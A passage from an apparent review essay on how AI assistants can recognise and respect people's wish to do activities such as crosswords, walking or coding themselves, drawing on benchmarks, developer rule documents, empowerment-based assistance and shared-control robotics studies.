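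Refusing help is stronger evidence than editing it. If the crossword solver turns down the offer to solve the crossing clues, he is acting much like the man in Suits's labyrinth who turns down the helicopter. The solver might also refuse because he expects wrong answers, but that becomes less plausible once the assistant has given him several correct ones.

Developers could also ask for a rating the next day, when the man would know whether the solution had spoiled his evening. However, Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A delayed rating would therefore add information about the evening, but it would not be a neutral record of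 it.

### Inferring the value behind a choice

Even an assistant with a long record of someone's choices has to work out what those choices have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models predict a person's choices from the person's values or from superficial features of what they chose before. Each model was shown 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The test question then swapped the styles, so the tool that avoided harm now used informal language.

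Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta predicted that the user would follow the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time on average, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the value raised the average to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Their written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

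These scores don't show that the models reasoned badly, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value. When they told human participants which value the user preferred, the participants predicted the matching choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials. Language models also did well when told the values, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the values from examples. None of the human studies tested people on the full task, so the benchmark does not show whether people would infer the values better than the models did. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

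The design would work well for testing process value, which the benchmark does not include. A crossword solver who always chooses hints over solutions is usually choosing the shorter answer too, so an assistant could conclude that he likes brevity. To distinguish this from a wish to solve the clue himself, a researcher could offer him a choice between a three-paragraph hint and the single word THAMES. An assistant that had learned only that he likes brevity would predict that he would choose the word.

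The values in the benchmark are moral duties, such as keeping promises and correcting past mistakes, and social values, such as tradition and security. Ashkinaze and colleagues took the social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and left out his personal values, which include pleasure and stimulation. They also define a deep value as something a person wants to want, rather than simply wants. A love of crosswords might count as shallow by this standard, though an assistant would need to know about it to help someone plan a free evening.

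### Tests of support for users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much chatbots leave for people to do and decide. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. The researchers used a language model to write and select 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours, then gave all 3,000 to 25 chatbots. Another model marked each reply, starting from ten points and deducting for specific faults.

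Encourage Learning is the tested behaviour closest to giving a crossword hint. A user, typically a student, asks for help with a problem and tells the chatbot not to state the answer directly. The average score was only 33.5 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0 per cent, and the highest-scoring OpenAI model, GPT-5, got 42.9 per cent. The typical reply explained the problem in detail and then gave the answer. If chatbots give the answer even when users explicitly ask them not to, they are unlikely to be more careful when users only imply that they don't want it.

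However, the marking scheme rewards good teaching rather than leaving someone to enjoy a puzzle. A reply loses 4 points for asking no guiding questions, 4 for giving no background information and 2 for not helping the user continue learning. The hint about pronouncing "flower" differently could therefore score zero, though it might be exactly what the man wanted.

Another set of tests covers clarifying questions, using requests that leave out information the chatbot needs for a good answer. The average score was 24.2 per cent, but the newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 per cent, so chatbots can improve quickly at this. The crossword request is harder because it seems complete. A chatbot could have the clue, the number of letters and the solution, and still not ask whether the user wants the solution revealed.

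The tests of Avoid Value Manipulation may be the most relevant to deliberate inefficiency. In these tests, the user has an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must decide whether to follow it at the expense of an ordinary benefit such as money. The chatbots averaged 42.1 per cent for accepting the user's value instead of steering them towards the ordinary benefit. A mountaineer who refuses a helicopter also gives up an ordinary benefit for something that may seem odd to others. But the simulated users state their values, so the chatbot only has to respect them, not discover them.

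Marking all six behaviours takes some judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score 900 replies and compared their scores with those of the marking model. Agreement between the model and the average human score was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between one person and the rest averaged only 0.32, so people disagree considerably about what supports agency.

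Every test consists of one machine-written message in English and one reply. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend that future research prioritise longer conversations and repeated sessions. They also warn developers against training chatbots to maximise the scores, because such a chatbot might start quizzing people who only wanted a quick fact.

### Developers' rules and study modes

The companies' public rules for their models allow for hints, but do not specifically protect a user's enjoyment of an activity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that an assistant can misunderstand a task, for example by deleting every file when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. Users can override many of its defaults implicitly, because the assistant may also rely on context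 and the user's history. A man who has asked for hints every Sunday could therefore expect a hint this Sunday too.

The document leaves the assistant to notice such a pattern. The main changes to it listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models relate to teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company values human autonomy, so it wants models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. This more clearly protects a user who asks for a hint than one who expects the assistant to realise he wants one.

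In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to consider a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them and "background desiderata", which are standards a good answer should meet but that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer might expect the model to keep using the same programming language. A user's wish to solve the clue alone would also fit this description, though none of the examples concerns the pleasure of doing a task.

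The constitution also says that people may rely on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Askell and colleagues say the situation is different if the user wants to improve their own abilities, or if the model can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the user's interest. The first exception covers people who want to build a skill, but an experienced crossword solver may have no skill left to gain and still want to do the puzzle. The second could cover him if the model treats spoiling his evening as against his interest. The constitution also says the model should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

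Both companies caution that their models do not always follow these documents, so the rules are evidence only of how developers want the models to behave.

ChatGPT's study mode and Claude's learning mode guide students with questions and hints instead of just giving them the answer. Their purpose is to help the student understand the subject later, which is a result, so they don't show that developers already respect process value. If the student could gain the same understanding overnight, there would be no reason for a study mode to hold back the answer, but a crossword solver would still want to work out the puzzle.

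The two aims can also call for different help. A study mode might respond to the clue with a lesson on how cryptic crosswords disguise the word "river", followed by practice questions. This could help a beginner, but it would interrupt someone who only needed a nudge. Study modes show that developers can build an assistant that holds back a finished answer, but because the student usually has to switch the mode on, they do not show that an assistant can recognise when someone wants this.

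### Eliciting values instead of preferences

Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people what they care about when they choose, rather than inferring it from which answer they prefer. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people choose by that are not merely means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second reflects something they value for its own sake.

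In their method, a chatbot interviews each participant about a situation and asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks about a time when they acted on the value or about someone they admire for it. It then removes the criteria that matter only as a means to something else and records the rest on a "values card". A crossword solver's card might include the moment when a misleading word turns out to have a second meaning, but it would include finishing the grid before bed only if that mattered to him for its own sake.

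To combine the cards, the researchers show participants short stories about someone who moves from one value to another and ask whether the person has become wiser. The answers form a "moral graph", a network that links each value to ones that most participants consider wiser in a particular context. They then rank the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A developer could train a model to follow the highest-ranked value that applies to a conversation.

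A trial with 500 Americans produced 85 distinct values. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair position in the graph. These results are encouraging for a method of consulting people, but the researchers had not yet tested whether users would prefer a model trained this way. They also acknowledge that the language model that wrote the stories could have influenced participants' judgements. The situations concerned abortion, a child who won't do his homework, and weapons at the US Capitol riot, so the trial provides no evidence about hobbies.

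Values cards record why someone wants a hint, which comparisons don't. An assistant that knew the solver enjoys finding second meanings could help him in the same way with a riddle. But ranking values by wisdom suits process value less well, because one person may love solving clues while another only wants to settle an argument about the answer, and neither needs to become wiser. The method can keep their values separate by treating the two situations as different contexts, but the assistant then has to recognise which context it is in.

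Edelman and colleagues want new models of value to separate things like love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. This would help a system avoid mistaking compulsive scrolling for a wish for company. But it could also exclude some of the value people place on an activity itself. A system might dismiss a user's fondness for crosswords as a mere taste, when that taste should decide whether it offers a hint or the solution.

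### When a score replaces the aim

The methods described so far assume that later feedback will bring a system closer to what a person wants. Value capture, as Nguyen describes it, could make that feedback lead the system further away. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the simpler version comes to dominate their decisions. For example, a person may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count.

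A game also gives players a simple goal, but a striver can drop it when the game ends. The step counter's goal continues the next day and affects decisions that originally had a richer purpose, such as whether to go swimming, which might be better for the person's health but adds no steps.

Suppose the crossword solver switches to an app that counts how many days in a row he has completed the puzzle. He started because he enjoyed working out the clues, but after 200 days he mainly wants to protect his streak. At ten minutes to midnight, he asks for the last three solutions, gives the assistant five stars and returns the next day. His rating is sincere, and all the evidence the developer has suggests that he wants complete answers. If the developer trains the assistant on such ratings, it will offer solutions sooner, and he will have fewer chances to remember what he liked about the clues.

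Edelman and colleagues describe a similar process in companies. A user's wish for meaningful connection is reduced to engagement for a recommendation system, then to daily users for the company, and finally to quarterly revenue for its investors. Each measure leaves out more of what the user wanted, so even a developer who cares about users may improve the wrong thing.

Not every change of this kind is value capture. The solver may have grown tired of clues and found that he likes keeping a streak. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation, but he gives five stars in both cases, so a reward model trained on his ratings can't distinguish them. A delayed rating may not help, because by then he may judge his evenings by whether he kept the streak. It would be more informative to hide the counter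 for a few weeks and see whether he still asks for the last three solutions.

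## Helping someone who wants to do the task themselves

An assistant that correctly concludes that a man enjoys crosswords still has to decide what to do when he gets stuck. Giving him the solution would spoil the clue, but without help he may give up on the puzzle.

### Forms of help

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Both options get the person there, but only the second leaves them part of the task to do themselves.

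There are other forms of help too, and how well each one works depends on whether the activity has added value or the result has conditional value:

| Form of help | Added value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Provides the result but removes the enjoyment | Usually makes the result worthless |
| Removing the tedious parts | Works well if the assistant knows which parts are tedious | Works only if the accepted way allows it |
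| Giving hints | Works well if the hint leaves something to work out | Works if the person still counts the solution as their own |
| Providing a well-matched opponent | Gives the person a good contest | Works if the opponent really tries to win |
| Keeping the person safe | Works well if it doesn't interrupt | Works well unless danger is part of the accepted way |
| Staying out | Preserves the enjoyment but may leave the person stuck | Safest when the assistant is in doubt |

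A woodworker who loves cutting joints may be happy to have a machine sand the chair, since she keeps the part she enjoys. A mountaineer may consider a weather forecast acceptable help, but not a porter. Even someone who values an activity as well as its result may sometimes want another person or a machine to take over. If guests are due in ten minutes, a keen cook may gladly let a robot finish the sauce, because he still values the dinner itself.

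An opponent helps a player by making it harder for her to win. Someone who plays for the struggle usually wants an opponent about as strong as she is, and someone who wants a real victory gains nothing from an opponent who secretly lets her win. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review and meta-analysis of how much people enjoy playing against humans and computers, expresses doubt that even an AI that behaved exactly like a human would be as entertaining. An assistant might therefore help more by finding her a human opponent than by playing against her itself.

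The virtual-reality game in *What Can I Do for You* (2026) offers several levels of help. Players unlock a door by getting stones onto circles. They can push the stones themselves, give orders to an AI companion, agree on a plan with it and share the work, or let it push every stone. The door opens in all four cases, so in a model based only on outcomes, they would differ only in how much effort they save.

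### Whether to send the walker up by cable car

In the summit example, suppose an assistant could put the walker on the cable car without asking her. If she wants only the summit, she gains 1 point, because the ride is worth 10 and the short path she would otherwise take is worth 9. If the long walk has added value for her, she loses 1 point, because the ride is still worth 10 but the walk is worth 11. If the summit also has conditional value, the ride is worth nothing and she loses 11.

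Let p be the probability that she has process value. The average gain from sending her up unasked is:

- if it would be added value: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p
- if it would be conditional value: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 11 = 1 − 12p

The assistant should therefore give her a ride she hasn't asked for only if p is below 1/2 for added value, or below 1/12 for conditional value. Even if it is 90 per cent sure she wants only the summit, it should leave her alone if the other 10 per cent is the chance that the summit has conditional value. In the conditional case, the more the summit matters to her, the more certain the assistant has to be. If the summit were worth 20 points, she would lose 21 from an unwanted ride and the threshold would fall to 1/22.

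Asking her first avoids an unwanted ride. After one long walk, the observer in the earlier example put the probability of process value at 0.45. In the added-value case, sending her up without asking would gain 0.10 points on average. If the assistant asks and she answers truthfully, it arranges the ride only when she wants it, and the average gain rises to 0.55. Asking therefore adds 0.45 points, and is worthwhile if the bother to her is less than that. After three long walks the probability was 0.98, so asking would add only 0.02 points and the assistant should just let her walk.

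With conditional value, her answer is worth the most, about 0.92 points, when p is 1/12. The assistant therefore has the strongest reason to ask when it is already about 92 per cent sure that she would like the ride.

How much a question disrupts an activity depends on when the helper asks it. At the bottom of the hill, a question about the cable car takes the walker a few seconds to answer. Halfway along the ridge, the same question may break the absorption that Nguyen's strivers value, because it makes her think about why she is walking.

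### What a refusal reveals

The walker's answer can also settle questions that her path choices left open. After three long walks, process value (0.22) was still tied with a hidden lunch and a false belief as an explanation, and an unseen constraint (0.31) ranked higher.

Suppose the assistant offers her the cable car and she walks anyway. At β = 1, someone who enjoys the long walk would decline the ride about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who took the long path only because she thought the short one was hard, or could not use it, would decline about 5 per cent of the time, since the ride solves her problem. Her refusal therefore lowers the probability of a false belief to 0.03 and that of an unseen constraint to 0.04, and raises the probability of process value to 0.43.

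After she refuses the cable car, it is still just as likely that she wants lunch at the hut as that she values the activity itself, because the cable car doesn't stop at the hut. If the assistant offers a ride that does stop there and she refuses that too, the probability that she values the activity rises to about 0.82. An offer is most informative when it includes everything the person might want except doing the activity.

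She may still have other reasons to refuse, such as a fear of heights, the price of the ticket or doubts about the assistant.

### Teammates that help the player do well

Games let researchers test whether people will accept a worse result in exchange for a better role in producing it. In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five each try to destroy the crystal in the other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high "most valuable player" score got more votes than winning.

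The researchers then retrained AI teammates that had learned only to win. Simply rewarding them whenever the player did well went wrong. In simulated matches, these teammates followed the player around for the whole game and won far less often. They were getting credit for things the player would have done anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore subtracted what the player could already do:

gain = what the player is expected to achieve after the teammate's action − what the player would be expected to achieve with the original teammates

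The retrained teammates learned to make this gain positive. In one match, for example, a teammate left a monster for the player to defeat. Each of the 30 players then played 20 matches without knowing which kind of teammates they had.

| Players | Win rate, original teammates | Win rate, retrained teammates | Experience, original (1–5) | Experience, retrained (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 52% | 46.7% | 3.06 | 4.22 |
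| Top 30 per cent | 34% | 30% | 2.40 | 4.01 |

Players rated the matches with retrained teammates much more highly, although they earned an extra $2 for every win. The fall in the win rate is less certain. If the matches were evenly divided, each percentage comes from about 150 matches, and differences this small could be due to chance. However, the win rate also fell slightly in the simulated matches.

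These results suggest that people care about their own part in a team's success. They are weaker evidence of process value, because a high score and a spectacular moment are also results, and a player could want them in order to be admired. But measuring gains would be useful for deciding when to give hints. If the crossword solver was about to get the clue anyway, a hint gains him nothing and takes away the moment of getting it himself.

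*F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a newer system that lets players direct AI teammates by talking to them. In a study of 24 regular players of a shooting game, the most popular choices for enjoyment were these AI teammates and random human teammates, ahead of playing alone or directing teammates through a command wheel. The wheel also put the player in charge but came last on most measures, so control alone does not make help enjoyable.

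### Sharing control of a robot

Robots raise the same issue outside games. In shared control, a robot combines a person's commands with its own:

a = α × a_robot + (1 − α) × a_user

Here a is the movement the robot makes, a_robot is the movement it would choose, and a_user is the movement the person asks for. The person does all the steering when α = 0, and the robot does all of it when α = 1.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. As the robot's share of control (α) rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it. Longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of control (0.52). A lower α caused both, so the correlation doesn't show that people enjoyed the longer paths.

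Collier and colleagues review older studies in which people sometimes preferred control to ease. In one, participants with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control. In another, on robot-assisted feeding, people with impaired mobility tended to prefer modes that needed more effort and left them more control.

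People can want control over a task without valuing the activity itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to imagine using household robots with four levels of autonomy. Participants largely kept their sense of agency when they imagined having programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted alone. A woodworker who programmed a machine to build her chair might likewise feel in control but still miss doing the woodwork.

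### Increasing a person's options

Du and colleagues tried to avoid inferring goals altogether. Their assistant is designed to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens. In a simple, predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in a given time. If a walker can reach the summit, the hut or home, her empowerment is log 3. Clearing a fallen tree from the path to a lake raises it to log 4, whether or not she wants to go there.

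One test used a simulated person hemmed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred goals worked best when it considered only two goals, one of them correct. The person then always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, partly because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. With the empowerment assistant, which had no information about the goal, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps on average.

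Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Adding an approximate measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because landing would have left the pilot with fewer options.

This measure can easily miss the value someone places on the activity itself. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, opening a door adds nothing if another open door leads to the same place. By the same reasoning, clearing the long path to the summit adds nothing if the short path is already open, unless the state records the walker's route.

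Conditional value creates a worse conflict. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a version of empowerment that works in more complex settings, including a simulated cooking game, though the researchers did not test it with real people. They warn that it can conflict with goals that reduce a person's options. For example, having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one. The constitutive rules of a game also reduce options. In Suits's example, an assistant designed only to increase people's options would sign Smith's petition against the rule and ruin Jones's race.

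*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, partly because their actual goals keep changing. This would protect a mountaineer's wish to climb only if the possible goals included getting to the top on foot. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can also limit what bystanders can do. For example, a robot that cleared a hiking trail by piling branches on a cycle path would get in the way of cyclists.

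### Leaving the interesting decisions to the user

A more recent use of empowerment comes closer to removing only the tedious parts of a task. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write what is predictable and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, they took the longest continuation of a program that a language model considered likely enough:

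P(continuation | program so far) > 2^(−η)

The researchers choose the number η. A higher value lowers the required probability, so the assistant learns to write more before it stops.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Participants may have preferred it as much because it interrupted them less as because it let them make the decisions.

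Predictable work is not always tedious. Most stitches in a plain scarf are predictable, but a knitter may find making them restful. A stronger language model could also predict more of a program, so with the same cut-off it would probably write more and leave the programmer less to do. Developers would then have to keep adjusting the cut-off to preserve the programmer's share.

Hints also leave part of the work to the user, by giving incomplete information. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people can work out what a machine leaves unsaid. In a preregistered study, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. One assistant described each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other said only "battery low" when it predicted the listener would know which drone it meant, and used the time saved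 to warn about something else.

People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With this assistant, they also found more problems and more often rated its help as useful, without reporting greater mental demand. Das and colleagues shortened the alerts to save time, not to leave people something enjoyable to do. Their results show that an assistant can say less without confusing people, but a good crossword hint has to leave out something the solver doesn't yet know and will enjoy finding.

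### Buttons, timers and small nudges

The timing of help also matters. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that mistakes a scenic detour for inefficiency and changes the driver's route. The researchers compared two ways of letting people decide when help arrives, using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a grid to free a red one.

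The 66 participants formed three equal groups. One group had no help, and another could press a button to have an AI system make as many moves as they chose. The last group set a timer before each puzzle, and the system stepped in if they did nothing for that long. Everyone started each puzzle with $3, which fell by 1 cent a second and 5 cents for each move the system made. Participants received their average remaining balance as a bonus.

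All three groups made similar progress. People with the timer rated the system's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the button. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got. One participant with the timer described the help as "a gentle nudge". Another would have preferred a button, because it was hard to tell the difference between getting some help and having the puzzle done for them.

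The answers from the group without help may be more informative about how people value doing the task themselves. When Luo and colleagues asked this group what help they would have liked, 15 of the 22 asked for small nudges or clues, often just a single move. They thought they should make more than 80 per cent of the moves themselves to feel they had accomplished something. One said that hints "take away the satisfaction" of solving the puzzle, while another wanted to hand over the whole puzzle when stuck.

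These people had never used the system, so they were guessing what they would want. But many still wanted to do most of the work, even though the bonus gave everyone a reason to finish quickly. Someone solving a puzzle for fun, with no reason to hurry, would probably want even less help.

### Whether holding back is paternalistic

A chatbot that gives only a hint to someone who wants the answer is paternalistic, because it overrides his choice about how to spend his time, supposedly for his own good. If he has clearly asked for the answer, the chatbot should give it to him.

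Unrequested help can be paternalistic too. Putting the walker on the cable car because the climb looks tiring overrides her choice just as much as refusing to sell her a ticket. When a request is unclear, a mistake is easier to correct if the assistant starts with less help. A man who only wanted the word THAMES can get it by sending one more message. If he wanted to work it out himself, telling him the word would take away that chance.

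Sometimes, though, helping is more respectful than holding back. Someone who can't use their hands may need a robot arm to cook at all, so an assistant that didn't help would deny them the activity as well as the meal. Sharing control of the arm could let them do the parts they want to do themselves.

A harder case is someone who sincerely asks for more help than they would want on reflection, like the crossword solver who now mainly wants to keep his streak. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems trained to satisfy people in the short term may undermine their ability to act for themselves in the long term. It also suggests that assistants check in with users from time to time. A chatbot could keep giving the solver his answers, but ask after a month whether he still enjoys the puzzles this way. That would give him a chance to change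 his mind without the chatbot deciding for him.

People's wishes also change from day to day. Suppose the walker refused a ride last Saturday, and the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants to walk again today. It should not send her up without asking, but if the walk has no process value for her today, she would gain 1 point from a ride. The chance of that is 20 per cent, so her answer is worth 0.2 points on average. If each question bothers her by more than 0.2 points, asking every week would do more harm than good. Ellis and colleagues likewise object that clarifying questions can interrupt people's flow and become a burden.

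Letting the user set a default would avoid most of these questions. For example, the walker could tell the assistant never to suggest transport at weekends unless she asks. Luo and colleagues recommend letting people choose what triggers help, using conditions that are easy to understand, such as a period of inactivity.

But many people never change a default. Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial for setting the robot's share of control, which started at 0.5 for every task. In 54 per cent of 192 trials, the average setting stayed at or near 0.5, and people made a noticeable change during the task in only 16 per cent. The researchers accept that the starting point may have influenced participants' choices. If a company's assistant gives complete answers by default, most users could therefore leave it that way, and the company could wrongly conclude that they want complete answers.

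Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in the timer group by making people choose their settings before each puzzle. An assistant could similarly ask at the start of a new hobby, when a question interrupts nothing, and ask again only if the person's behaviour no longer fits the answer. The setting should apply only to that activity. Yang and colleagues found that people wanted more control over a robot when mistakes were dangerous, such as when it was making a snack for a child with allergies. Similarly, a walker who never wants to hear about cable cars may still want a warning about a coming storm.
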